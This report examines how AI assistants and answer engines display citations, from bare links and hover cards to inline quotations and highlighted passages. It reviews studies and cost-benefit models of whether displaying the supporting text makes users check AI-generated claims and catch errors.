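# Showing supporting text beside AI-generated claims or linking to the source: effects on whether users check

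## How AI answers show their sources and what checking a claim involves

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini often attach citations to their answers. A citation here is a mark, link or quotation that connects a statement in the answer to a document. Many are bare links, which give only a document's address or title, so the reader has to open it and find the relevant lines. Others provide inline evidence by showing the source's supporting sentences beside the claim or expanding them within the answer. Designers and researchers want to know whether inline evidence gets more people to check claims than bare links do, and whether those people then find more of the errors.

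Whether users check matters in practice because most of the claims in an AI answer may be right and a few wrong, and the wrong ones look just like the rest. The way the systems produce cited answers is much of the reason.

### From question to cited answer

An answer with web citations usually begins with a search. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* describes how ChatGPT rewrites a user's question into one or more targeted queries for a search provider, looks at the first results, and may then send narrower queries to other providers. Anthropic's *Web search tool* describes a similar process for Claude. The model determines from the prompt whether to search, and the software runs the search and returns the results. These two steps can repeat several times before the model gives a final response with cited sources.

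After retrieving documents, the system writes an answer. *Search Engines in the AI Era* (Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2025) describes this step for "answer engines", the paper's name for search tools that return a written answer with sources. The system puts the user's question and the retrieved documents into one long prompt and instructs a large language model (a program trained on a vast body of text to produce more text) to write a self-contained answer from those documents. Citations appear beside the statements that the documents are meant to support.

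Some AI systems find sources before writing an answer, and others find them afterwards. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) reviews 134 papers on systems that tie generated text to evidence. Of the 126 approaches that draw on outside documents, 58% find the documents before writing, 18% look for them afterwards, and 4% search while writing. In the other 20%, the user supplies the documents. The order matters to anyone checking a claim, because a source found after writing did not inform the sentence it supports and was only matched to it later.

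AI answers can contain errors even when the search goes well. Venkit and colleagues name three known weaknesses: language models invent information even when the prompt includes authoritative sources, answer engines are poor at judging whether their own citations are accurate, and nobody has found a reliable way to make a model write only from the documents it is given. Models also draw on their training, which may be out of date. A true claim can therefore have a citation to a page that never mentions it.

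### Three faults, and which of them a passage can expose

In a study published in June 2025, Venkit and colleagues observed 21 people with technical expertise, many of them doctoral students or industry specialists, in 90-minute video sessions. Participants put questions from their own fields to Google Search and to one of three answer engines (Perplexity, Bing Copilot or YouChat). Two complaints tied as the most common: that the answers lacked detail, and that a source did not support the claim attached to it. All 21 participants encountered misattributed sources. One of them accepted a statement as valid but could not find it anywhere in the cited page. Nineteen also objected to a subtler form of the problem, in which an engine presented only one side of an argument from a source that gave both.

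Inline evidence is well suited to exposing citations that don't support their claims. A citation supports a claim if the source's text states or implies it, and readers can judge that directly when both texts are on the screen. With only a link, they have to search the whole document to establish that support is missing, which is much harder than finding support that is there.

A source can also support a claim and still be wrong. Venkit and colleagues cite the case of Google's AI search recommending glue on pizza because it had treated a sarcastic web post as fact. The post matched the advice, so a reader comparing the two would have found no discrepancy. A supporting passage reveals this kind of error only when it contains a clue, such as an old date or a joke that the reader recognises. Facts about the source help more. Participants in the study dismissed a LinkedIn post cited on a scientific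 question and a page about Windows 10 that they considered outdated, in both cases because they knew what the document was. OpenAI's advice to users addresses both unsupported claims and unreliable sources. It recommends opening the source to see that it supports the answer, checking when it was published or updated, and using an authoritative source when accuracy matters.

The remaining fault is a source that does not exist. According to RPI Libraries' November 2025 help page, *I can’t find the citations that ChatGPT gave me*, invented references were most common from late 2022 through most of 2024, when ChatGPT could not search the web and produced plausible titles from its training alone. The librarians consider them less of a problem now. A bare link makes an invented source fairly easy to detect, because the link is dead or a search for the title finds nothing. A quotation helps only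 if software copied it from a real document, because a language model that writes the quotation itself can invent the words as well as the title.

Some systems are built so that they cannot cite a passage that doesn't exist. Anthropic offers developers a citation function that splits the supplied documents into sentences and passes them to the model with the question. The citations then point to specific locations, such as a range of pages in a PDF or a range of characters in a plain text file. Because the software extracts the quoted text from those locations, Anthropic's *Citations* guarantees that every citation is a valid pointer to a supplied document. The reader still has to judge whether the cited passage supports the claim.

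No display helps with a claim that has no citation at all, and 18 of the 21 participants came across claims of that sort.

### One claim in six displays

Suppose an assistant writes, "Smart meters cut household water use in Aldmoor by 18%," and cites a forty-page report by the town's water company (both the town and the report are invented). Page 23 of the report reads, "Household use fell by 18% between 2021 and 2023. In those years the company fitted smart meters and banned hosepipes for two summers." The figure is right, but the report does not attribute the whole fall to the meters, so the citation does not fully support the claim. A careful reader could notice this by comparing the claim with the passage.

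Fully checking a claim takes six steps: noticing the citation, opening it, finding the passage, reading it, comparing it with the claim, and returning to the answer. Each way of showing sources leaves different steps to the reader.

| Display form | What the reader sees | What the reader has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Source list at the end | Nothing at the claim; nine titles below the answer, the report among them | Notice the list, work out which title belongs to the claim, open the report, find page 23, read, compare, return |
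| Numbered link | A small 3 after the claim, linked to the report | Notice the number, open the report, find page 23, read, compare, return |
| Hover card | The same number; resting the pointer on it brings up the report's title and publisher | Notice the number, point at it, then open the report, find page 23, read, compare, return |
| Expandable passage | A button that unfolds the two sentences under the claim | Notice the button, open the passage in place, read, compare, close it |
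| Quotation always in view | The two sentences, printed beside the claim | Notice the quotation, read, compare |
| Link to the highlighted passage | A link that opens the report at page 23 with the two sentences in colour | Notice the link, open it, read, compare, return |

The term "hover card" covers two different designs. Some cards show only a title and publisher, which tells the reader what kind of document is cited for the claim but leaves them to find the passage. Others show the supporting sentences themselves, so the reader can check the claim without leaving the answer. Both designs depend on having a pointer. OpenAI and Google describe their hover previews as desktop features, so a reader on a phone may get only a plain link.

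Finding the passage probably takes the most work in this example, since the report is forty pages long, and the last three displays in the table remove that step. The reader still has to compare the passage with the claim, which here means noticing the hosepipe ban and seeing why it matters. If the display cuts the quotation off after the first sentence, the reader finds "18%" in both texts and moves on, satisfied. With a link to the highlighted passage, the reader has to open another document but can see the next line of the report there.

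A claim's checking effort is the total time and work that these steps take. Whether people check only when that effort is close to zero is a separate question.

### Citation styles in research and in products

Schreieder and colleagues distinguish six citation styles in the research literature. In-line citations place a reference directly after the claim. A citation report lists the references separately from the text. Some systems show only the passage they retrieved or used, mostly for evaluation. Narrative citations work the reference into the sentence, as in "according to the company's 2023 report". Highlight gradients colour words in the answer and the source to show where the source influenced the answer. Quotes embed verbatim excerpts in the answer.

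In-line citations are the most common style, used in 62% of the studies. Unlike inline evidence, an in-line citation is usually only a reference placed within the text, so the reader may still have to search a whole document. Schreieder and colleagues make the same distinction, saying that in-line citations let users verify individual claims, while quotes and highlight gradients also let them identify the supporting words directly. They base this judgement on the design of the styles, which their survey did not test on readers.

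One reason supporting sentences are rare may be that many systems identify only the document they used and so have no specific sentence to show. In 43% of the studies in the survey, the system cites a whole document, and in 40% it cites a paragraph. Only 12% cite single sentences, and 2% cite individual words or word fragments. The finer levels were growing faster as of the survey's search in February 2025, so these proportions may have changed.

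Commercial products in late 2026 fall roughly into two groups. Assistants that search the open web mostly give links. In ChatGPT, selecting a citation opens the source, and hovering over it on a desktop computer shows what OpenAI calls a preview. A Sources button, when available, opens a list of the cited pages and other relevant links. In August, Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI Makes The ChatGPT Sources Less Visible* (2026) reported that this button had sometimes moved into a three-dot menu, which adds a click. It was unclear whether this was a test or a permanent change.

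By contrast, Google has made sources more visible in AI Overviews and AI Mode, the generated answers in its search engine. In February 2026 it announced pop-ups for groups of links, which Search Engine Journal described as showing site names, icons and short descriptions. In May, Budaraju (2026) announced in *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search* that more links would appear right next to the relevant text, and that pointing at one would show the website's name or the page's title. She says the preview is meant to make people confident about clicking, since they may hesitate when they do not know where a link leads. That aim is reasonable, but it differs from helping people verify a sentence, and a card with a page title does little to help the Aldmoor reader do that.

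The Gemini app links sources to claims even more loosely. According to Google's *View related sources from Gemini Apps*, a Sources button below or within the response opens a side panel of links, but some responses have no button. Google says the panel contains sources and "related content", so a link there may not be the basis of any particular claim. An October 2024 version of the same help page, *View related sources & double-check responses from Gemini Apps*, also described a function for double-checking responses, which the current page no longer mentions. Claude's web search comes a little closer to inline evidence, since Anthropic says it includes citations, source links and relevant quotes "when appropriate".

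Assistants that answer from a user's own files tend to show the supporting passage. The clearest case is Gemini Notebook, which Google called NotebookLM until July 2026. More than 30 million people use it, according to Woodward (2026), *NotebookLM is now Gemini Notebook*. Users can hover over a citation to see the full quoted text and select it to see the quote in context, according to Google's *Use chat in Gemini Notebook*. This combines two of the displays in the table. Google's *Frequently asked questions* notes that the product cites very short sources whole, without a quoted passage. Adobe's AI Assistant also shows the passage in context. Selecting a citation opens the file with the relevant content highlighted, according to Adobe's *Review citations and source content*.

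None of the companies gives a reason for the split. One plausible explanation is that an assistant that holds the user's files can point to a place in them more easily than to a place on somebody else's website. Another is that web search companies have to consider publishers, who want visitors, and a quotation that answers the reader's question gives the reader less reason to visit. Links also have advantages of their own. Shape of AI, a guide to design patterns for AI products, recommends quotations and highlights for verifying a specific fact, but warns that they can make readers focus on a single source too early, whereas lightweight links help them explore a topic further.

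### Looking at a source and catching an error

Studies of citation displays measure whether people look at the sources and whether looking lets them catch errors. Researchers usually record looking as clicks on citations or pauses of the pointer over them. To measure whether people catch errors, researchers need answers whose errors are known in advance, and they have to ask people which claims they accept. Accepting a wrong output is called overreliance, and rejecting a right one is called underreliance. A display that made readers suspicious of everything would reduce overreliance only by increasing underreliance.

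Venkit and colleagues measured how often participants looked at sources by counting hovers and clicks. With each of the three answer engines, participants hovered over about two citations on average, and they clicked on an average of 1.29 with Perplexity, 1.07 with YouChat and 0.76 with Bing Copilot. On Google Search they hovered over about 12 results and clicked on 3.8. The comparison with Google is of limited use, because a page of search results contains no finished answer and people have to open a result to learn anything. The participants were also experts who were thinking aloud and whom the researchers had encouraged to click, so people at home may well look at sources less often.

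On debate topics, participants looked at far more citations when the question ran against their own opinion. They hovered over 2.95 citations and clicked on 1.72 on average, compared with 1.08 and 0.48 when the question agreed with them. These figures come from the paper's table; its running text swaps the hover and click figures for opposing questions. The displays were the same in both cases, so how much readers look at citations depends in good part on whether they are already inclined to doubt the answer.

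Bing Copilot's results show that counts of hovers and clicks settle little by themselves. Copilot was the only engine with a hover card, and its users reported a better understanding of where the information came from. One of them expected the card to get more people to check. Yet Copilot's users hovered no more than the others and clicked the least. Perhaps the card gave them enough information, or perhaps it reassured them and they stopped there. The difference may also be due to chance, since only seven people used each engine, or to other differences between the three products.

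Such counts are even harder to compare when the displays differ more. A quotation that is always in view requires no click, so a reader who checks every claim against it looks the same in the logs as one who never checks. Hovering can be enough to check a claim in Gemini Notebook, but in Google Search it may show only the name of a website. And a person can open the Aldmoor report, find the 18% figure on page 23, and still believe that the meters caused it.

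## Why the cost of checking should affect whether people check

A reader who opens a cited report usually finds that the claim was right, so checking is worthwhile only if the occasional error it catches would have done enough harm to justify all the time spent reading. A simple cost-benefit model makes this condition exact and gives a reason to expect people to read a passage beside a claim when they would not open a link.

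### The value of one check

Let p be the chance, as the reader sees it, that a claim is wrong. Let d be the chance that checking would reveal the error if there is one, L the loss from acting on the wrong claim, and c the checking cost in time and effort. A check saves L only when the claim is wrong and the reader discovers it, so its average saving is p × d × L. It is worth making when

p × d × L > c

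Suppose that acting on a wrong claim would lead to 600 seconds of repair work, and that the reader expects one claim in twenty to be wrong. Opening the cited document takes 45 seconds and reveals 90% of errors. Reading an inline passage takes 8 seconds but reveals only 70%, because the passage may leave out the line that matters, as would happen in the Aldmoor example if the quotation omitted the hosepipe ban. These figures are invented, and real checking times vary with the document and the claim.

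| Chance of error and loss | Opening the document | Reading the inline passage |
|---|---|---|
| p = 5%, L = 600 s | 27 − 45 = −18 s | 21 − 8 = +13 s |
| p = 1%, L = 600 s | 5.4 − 45 = −39.6 s | 4.2 − 8 = −3.8 s |
| p = 5%, L = 6,000 s | 270 − 45 = +225 s | 210 − 8 = +202 s |

In the first row, a reader with the same doubts in both cases should read a displayed passage but ignore a bare link. With a loss of 600 seconds, the passage is worth reading once p exceeds about 1.9%, but the document is worth opening only above about 8.3%. Between those two values, a sensible reader checks the claim if the passage is displayed but not if there is only a link.

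In this model, checking can be worthwhile even when it takes more than a few seconds. When the loss is ten times larger, checking is worth 45 seconds, and opening the document is better than reading the passage because it catches more errors. People would check only when it took almost no effort if they nearly always saw p or L as tiny, which may be true of casual questions but is hardly true of a drug dose.

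Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, derive an expression of the same form for a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI system, or give it to the system and check the result. Their "verification surplus" multiplies the chance that the AI is wrong by the chance of detecting the error and by the value of correcting it, then subtracts the cost of verification. Unlike the simpler formula, theirs deducts the work of redoing the task from the value of a correction, so an error that takes more work to fix is less worth finding. They also let the worker choose how much effort to put into checking, with each extra bit of effort revealing fewer new errors. Under these assumptions, a slight difference in skill at spotting errors can lead one worker to do the task by hand and another to delegate it.

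For many people, time is a poor measure of the cost of checking. *Alignment Debt* (2025) lists intermittent connections, paywalls, scarce local reference sources and the price of mobile data among the things that make checking harder in low-resource settings. Showing the supporting text beside the claim would avoid several of these problems because the reader wouldn't have to load another page.

Checking that takes a lot of effort can reduce use of AI as well as increase overreliance. Some participants in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026) stopped using AI for tasks that it could in principle perform, because prompting, checking and repairing its output took more effort than doing the tasks without it.

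### Better systems and weaker checks

As AI systems improve, p falls and readers have less reason to check, which can increase the number of errors they accept. In the inline passage example, with a loss of 600 seconds, a reader who checks every claim when 5% are wrong catches 70% of the errors and accepts 15 wrong claims per thousand. If a better system gets only 1.8% wrong, checking takes more time than it saves on average, so the reader stops checking and accepts all 18. The reader is still better off overall, having saved the time of a thousand checks, but anyone who relies on the reader's work receives slightly more errors without sharing in that saving.

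*Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (2025) uses an economic model of the same trade-off, starting from the AI's error rate. In its numerical example, a cheaper AI model invents an answer 20% of the time and a more expensive one 13% of the time. If fewer than about a quarter of users have a lot to lose from a wrong answer, the cheaper model is the better choice, and its users make up for the extra risk by checking more. The calculation assumes rational users, so it isn't evidence of what real users do.

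A quicker check can also be less reliable. In the last row of the table, a reader who stops at the passage is on average 23 seconds per claim worse off than one who opens the document. The reader may well not notice this loss, because d is as hard to judge as p. Someone who takes the passage as complete proof will put its d at 100% and its value at 292 seconds, and will see no reason to open the document. In that case, an inline passage helps readers who would otherwise have checked nothing but harms those who would have read the document.

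### Judging a link before opening it

Before readers check a claim, they have to guess how much effort it will take and what it will reveal. Information foraging theory, which Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card developed at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center in the 1990s, deals with such guesses. It draws on ecologists' models of how animals look for food. In these models, an animal leaves a patch when it could expect to do better elsewhere, allowing for the journey. Pirolli and Card proposed that people treat pages and collections of documents in much the same way. People can't see the page behind a link, so they judge it by what they can see, such as the link's wording, its address and the text around it. Pirolli and Card called the resulting impression "information scent".

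A small numbered link gives readers almost no clue about what they will find if they click. A hover card with a title and publisher gives them more, but it can also discourage checking, because a respectable publisher makes the claim seem less likely to be wrong. With an inline passage, readers don't have to guess because the text is already there.

The theory fits checking less well than searching, because someone checking a claim already has an answer. The link offers them only a small chance of learning that the answer is wrong. A reader who feels finished may therefore ignore a link whose scent would be strong enough for someone still looking for an answer.

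### Mazes with a fallible helper

Before 2023, most experiments had found that explanations from an AI system did not stop people accepting its mistakes. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suspected that checking the explanations had been too much work. If following an explanation takes as long as doing the task, a person gains little by reading it. They tested this idea in five experiments with 731 people recruited online in the United States.

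For each maze, participants had to pick the correct exit out of four. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% accuracy of people working alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw the AI's route. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, that route passed through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully would find the error. The study measured overreliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

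| What varied | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the maze (10 × 10, 25 × 25 or 50 × 50 squares), with or without a highlighted route | 340 | The route reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, with no clear difference in the other two sizes |
| A highlighted route or the same route in words ("left, up, right") | 340, half of them from the first experiment | More overreliance with the words, in medium and large mazes |
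| How plainly the route showed the error, in the largest mazes | 286, of whom 31 were new | Least overreliance when the route turned blue after crossing a wall |
| Payment of 1 cent or 50 cents per correct maze, in the largest mazes | 114 | Less overreliance at 50 cents |
| How much reward people would give up to see the route | 76 | More in medium mazes than in small ones, and more for a highlighted route than for words |

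The comparison between highlights and written directions is the closest to the difference between showing supporting text beside a claim and only linking to the source. Written directions, like a linked forty-page report, contain everything needed to expose a wrong answer but are laborious to use. In an exploratory comparison, people given written directions accepted as many wrong answers as people given no explanation.

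The blue route reduced overreliance to 0%, which shows that people reject an answer when its error is obvious. However, only 15 people saw that version, and the colour change removed the need to check rather than just making checking easier. A citation display would have to mark the unsupported words in the claim to have the same effect.

Overreliance is also only an indirect measure of checking. Highlighting the route may have led more people to check, or it may have helped the same number check successfully. The payment experiment gives clearer evidence of whether people chose to check, because the mazes and routes were the same at both pay rates. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer paid more, so at least some of the wrong suggestions accepted at the lower rate must have been accepted because people chose to put in less effort.

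The final experiment measured how much participants would pay for the explanation. They could earn 100 credits for solving a maze with the suggestion alone, or a smaller sum for solving it with the route as well. The smaller sum went up or down after each choice. On average, participants gave up 17 more credits for the route in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for a written one. The sums were tiny, since 100 credits were worth at most ten cents, but both differences were in the direction the cost-benefit account predicts.

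Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected the route to help in medium mazes too, but it did not, and they suggest that those mazes were not hard enough. This is plausible, but it points to a weakness in the theory. Unless somebody measures the effort of checking beforehand, almost any null result can be attributed to differences in effort that were too small. Errors were also easier to spot in the mazes than in real citations, because a wrong answer always came with visibly flawed evidence, whereas a citation can lead to a passage that agrees with a false claim.

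### Which answers a passage can settle

In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argue more broadly that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. They define success as complementary performance, where the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. This is possible in a maze because a route is slow to find but quick to check. Fok and Weld compare the maze to NP-complete problems in computer science, whose solutions are also hard to find but easy to confirm.

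Fok and Weld support the argument with a table of 29 results from earlier experiments. They judged that the explanation did not allow verification in 24 of them. In 21 of those, the team failed to achieve complementary performance, which means beating both the person and the AI. In the other three, the team achieved it both with and without the explanation. In all five results where the explanation allowed verification, the team achieved complementary performance. The split is impressive, but Fok and Weld sorted the studies after the outcomes had been published, and deciding whether an explanation allows verification takes some judgement. A blind sorting by other people would be more convincing.

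Most of the failures came from tasks such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend or whether a review is fake. Explanations for these tasks usually list the features that influenced the AI's answer, such as the defendant's age. A person can find that list reasonable and still not know whether the prediction is right. No explanation could settle this, because the outcome depends partly on things that neither the person nor the AI can know. Fok and Weld conclude that most tasks do not allow easy verification, whatever the explanation.

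Cited answers are a fairly favourable case for checking. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, the question is where Albert Einstein was born, and a highlighted sentence from a trusted source that names Ulm is enough to verify the answer. They contrast it with a film review that an AI has classed as positive, with the praise for the special effects highlighted. The display looks the same and the highlights are accurate, but they don't let the reader verify the classification, because the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible.

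Many claims in AI answers are more like the film review. A passage can confirm that a town's water use fell by 18%, but not that a report's overall conclusion is favourable or that a country has the most forest per person in the world. Fok and Weld discuss a similar case, in which the question is which of a maze's three exits has the shortest route. They expect that showing one route won't help much, but showing the shortest route to each exit will. A claim that something is the largest, the first or the only one likewise needs evidence about the other candidates, which a single quotation seldom contains.

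Checking can also go wrong when the AI's answer is correct. If the explanation is bad, the person may reject the answer or have to solve the problem from scratch. For citations, the equivalent is a true claim whose cited source does not support it. The formula for the value of a check leaves out these outcomes, so it somewhat overstates the value of checking, especially where true claims often have bad citations.

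Fok and Weld also question the usual definition of overreliance, which counts every accepted error as a failure. If an AI is right 99.999% of the time and a person 60% of the time, accepting the AI's answer is a good decision even when that answer is wrong. They prefer to judge the person's strategy by its expected result. By that standard, skipping a check is careless at p = 20% but not at p = 1%, even if the reader accepts an error as a result.

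### Habit and trust

One objection is that people don't consciously calculate whether to click on a citation. Vasconcelos and colleagues say that people weigh costs and benefits subconsciously, which answers the objection but makes the weighing hard to observe. The more serious objection is that people don't weigh costs and benefits at all. On this view, some people check by habit, others trust the machine, and both have decided before they read the claim.

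*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) provides the best evidence for the objection. In the study, apparently run in 2025, 199 people each got six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot built on GPT-4.1. The chatbot answered each question with links to its sources, and three of the six answers each person saw were wrong. Participants could ask the chatbot more questions, press a button to open a Google search, or use any other resource, while a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

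Of 199 people, 82 opened sources other than AI tools on all six questions, 63 on none, and 54 on some. Differences between people explained much of the variation in this behaviour, and differences between questions explained almost none. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open such sources. Whether the chatbot's answer was right made no difference, as one would expect if readers cannot tell which answers are wrong.

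These results fit the cost-benefit model better than they first appear to. Trust in a chatbot is partly a belief that its answers are rarely wrong, so a trusting person has a low p. The stakes were ten pence for every question and the search button was always one click away, so the model predicts that a person whose p stayed roughly constant would check either everything or nothing. Participants were more likely to open non-AI sources when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, as the model predicts for a higher p. The trust measure also has a weakness, because Yazan and colleagues took it after the task, and people who had checked and found errors may have reported less trust as a result.

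The experiment does not show that people weighed the effort of checking, because it never varied how much effort a check took. But it counts against the claim that people check only when checking takes almost no effort, since 82 people opened outside pages for every question. They were paid and had a search button in front of them, so the proportion of people who check at home is probably lower. Only about 1% of the non-AI pages people visited came from the chatbot's own links. Those who checked were mostly looking for a second opinion rather than checking whether the cited source supported the answer.

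Visiting more non-AI pages was not associated with accuracy, perhaps because Yazan and colleagues had chosen questions on which search results conflict or mislead. In the model's terms, d was low. Participants who were weighing effort against benefit well would have stopped checking this way if they had known this, but they received no feedback that would have let them learn it.

Some people say that stakes and doubt affect whether they check. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verify what they get from a language model, 51% said they do so selectively, and 11% said they never do. One participant reported checking more when a wrong answer would do more harm, when the answer seems illogical, and when they can't judge it from their own knowledge. These reasons correspond to L and p, though people are not always right about why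 they do things.

A single rule can also combine trust with the effort of checking. *PA-User* (2026) describes simulated users who accept, verify or discard each item depending on how much they trust it, the stakes of the subject and how much effort they have left. Medical questions have a stakes value of 0.95 and casual ones 0.20, and a user with nothing at stake accepts everything. Because these users are programs, they show only that the explanations based on trust and effort are compatible.

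Experiments that raise the stakes are a stronger test of the model, because people who weigh costs should respond. They do, but only in part. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants who were paid for accuracy asked for AI advice less often and gave more correct answers, but they still said "I don't know" far less than people without access to AI. Shaw and Nave (2026) report something similar in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. In three experiments, 1,372 people answered reasoning questions and could consult a chatbot that the researchers had set up to be right or wrong. In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without AI when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. In a later experiment, payment for each correct answer combined with immediate feedback improved performance, but a faulty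 chatbot still made people less accurate.

Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with hardly any scrutiny. They adapted their questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles with tempting wrong answers that a few seconds of arithmetic can usually rule out. Participants could check the AI's answer without opening a document or finding a passage, yet many still accepted it when it was wrong. Making answers easier to check does little for readers who never consider that the answer might be wrong.

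## What users do and say outside the laboratory

In March 2025, people who saw an AI summary on a Google results page clicked on one of its cited sources in about 1% of visits. The figure comes from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, which analyzed a month of browsing by 900 US adults who had agreed to let an app track them. Of about 69,000 different searches, 18% produced an AI summary. The typical summary was 67 words long, and 88% of summaries cited at least three sources.

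| What people did next | Pages with an AI summary | Pages without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked on a source cited in the summary | 1% | n/a |
| Clicked on an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

In the remaining visits, about two-thirds of the total, people searched Google again or went to a site that was not among the links.

Pew had the address of every page people visited but no record of their clicks. Its researchers reran each search in April, using a scraping service, and compared the links on the new page with the address the person had visited next. They counted only the first three sources in each summary, so they missed clicks further down the list, but when a link appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results, they attributed the click to the summary. They counted a session as ended when someone left the browser for five seconds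 or more, which would include switching to another app to look something up.

Longer searches and questions produce summaries more often, so the gap between 8% and 15% might have come from the kind of search rather than the summary. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, using a statistical model of the same data that controlled for each search's length and wording and each person's habits. The gap remained, though it was smaller for longer searches. They make no causal claim, because Google decides which searches get a summary.

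### Google's objections and a field experiment

Google disputes that AI Overviews have reduced traffic to websites, according to Business Today (2025). The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link* contrasts Pew's result with Google's suggestion that AI answers might bring websites more clicks. The economist Saharsh Agarwal, interviewed by Seufert in *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, says Google has also argued that the lost clicks were of little value.

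A randomised experiment in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) counts against these objections. In January and February 2026, Agarwal and Sen recruited 1,065 US Chrome users, who installed a browser extension for two weeks. For 374 of them, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up. Another 396 saw Google as usual. On searches that triggered an AI Overview, people who saw it made 0.38 clicks to outside websites per search, compared with 0.61 for people whose extension hid it. On searches that didn't trigger one, the groups hardly differed.

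In a later article, Agarwal and Sen reported that clicks fell by 39.8%. They also found no difference between the groups in how long people stayed on the pages they opened or how quickly they left them. If summaries removed only worthless visits, the remaining visits should have scored better on these measures.

This dispute is mainly about publishers' traffic. People who see no summary have no AI claim to check, so their extra clicks cannot be checks. Most were probably looking for the answer itself. The fall from 0.61 to 0.38 therefore does not show that summaries make people check less.

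Clicks on the summary's own links are more relevant. Agarwal and Sen report that these made up about 8% of all clicks, and in the interview Ananya Sen describes this share as higher than Pew's figure of 1%. But Pew's figure is a share of visits, not clicks. In Pew's data, people clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary, so the summary's links received roughly one click in nine. The two studies' results are therefore closer than they look, although Agarwal and Sen do not say exactly which clicks their 8% is a share of.

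Estimates of how often people click on anything after a Google search also vary widely. On pages without a summary, Pew found that users clicked a result in 15% of visits, whereas about half of such searches in Agarwal and Sen's control group led to at least one outside click. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* cites an analysis in which as many as 68% of US Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click to a website, so about a third led to one. These studies covered different people and devices and counted clicks differently. Pew's 1% is good evidence that clicks on cited sources are rare, but the true rate could easily be two or three times as high.

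### Clicks from ChatGPT and Wikipedia

ChatGPT users also seldom follow links to outside websites. In *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026) analysed US desktop browsing records from October 2024 to July 2025, when OpenAI was introducing web search in ChatGPT. People followed a link to an outside website in 5.4% of 409,133 ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of 61.7 million Google queries. The monthly figure for ChatGPT rose from about 2.6% to a peak of about 6.7%, perhaps partly because more users gained access to search.

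A ChatGPT session is a much larger unit than a Google query. Shi and colleagues counted a whole conversation as one session unless the user paused for more than an hour, so a session could contain many answers, and the click rate per answer must be lower than 5.4%. But many sessions involved no web search and may have offered nothing to click on, so the data cannot show whether the click rate for answers with citations was higher or lower than 5.4%.

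Shi and colleagues also report that 74.4% of the households that used ChatGPT never followed a link from it in ten months, compared with 9.6% for Google. The average household had only about seven ChatGPT sessions but more than 200 Google queries, so the contrast is less striking than it sounds. If every household had seven sessions, each with a 5.4% chance of a click, about two-thirds would never click a link. The figure is therefore weak evidence that a large group of people refuse on principle to look at sources.

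How often people followed links varied considerably with what they were working on. Shi and colleagues could not see the prompts, so they classified sessions by the other websites the household had visited within fifteen minutes. People followed links in 13.6% of sessions near visits to programming sites and in 12.9% of those near visits to academic sites. The rates were among the lowest near visits to reference sites, where one might expect people to care about facts. Programmers and researchers may be more careful, but they may equally be opening a tool they want to use or a paper they want to read.

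People also rarely clicked on citations before AI answers existed. *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia* (Piccardi, 2020) found that over a month, English Wikipedia readers clicked on a reference in 0.29% of page views. *Navigating Knowledge* (2025), a review that covers the same research, reports that in 2019 more than 35 million reference links received about 14 million clicks in a month.

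The rate for AI Overviews is higher than Wikipedia's, but this does not mean that readers check Google's summaries more carefully. A person may open a long Wikipedia article for a single date and trust the volunteer editors to have checked it. Wikipedia's readers also clicked more often on references in short or lower-quality articles. Piccardi takes this to suggest that they use references mainly when the article lacks the information they want. If so, many of their clicks are attempts to find more information rather than to check a claim.

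Wikipedia readers clicked on references about four times as often on desktop computers (0.56% of page views) as on phones (0.13%). AI Overviews can also take more effort to check on a phone, where the sources may stay hidden until the reader selects "Show more", as Chapekis and colleagues point out. The gap on Wikipedia is consistent with the idea that extra effort discourages checking. But people also use phones in different places and for different questions, so comparing devices is a poor substitute for an experiment on effort.

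### When a missing click is not a missing check

People often have no reason to check an answer. Someone who asks what year a film came out may recognise the answer at once, or may lose nothing if it is wrong. A click rate of 1% across all searches is therefore weak evidence of how often people check when they have good reason to.

People can also check without clicking a citation. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, many participants opened outside pages but hardly ever the chatbot's links. If people at home do the same, counting citation clicks misses nearly all of their checking. Some of the visits that Pew classed as further Google searches may have been attempts to confirm the summary, and others were surely new questions. Shi and colleagues list other reasons a click may be missing: the answer was enough, the user gave up on the task, or the browser did not record where a visit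 came from.

None of these records compares a bare link with a supporting passage. Agarwal and Sen varied whether people saw a summary, and the other researchers studied existing products without changing them. People may click rarely because they check only when it takes almost no effort, because they mostly ask questions that need no checking, or because they prefer to run a second search. To separate these explanations, researchers have to change the display while keeping the questions the same.

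### How people describe their own checking

In surveys, people describe themselves as fairly careful. For *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US adults in May 2025 who used at least one of nine AI systems, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, every month. Of these, 94.7% said they verified answers some of the time, 3.9% said they never did, and 1.4% said they always did.

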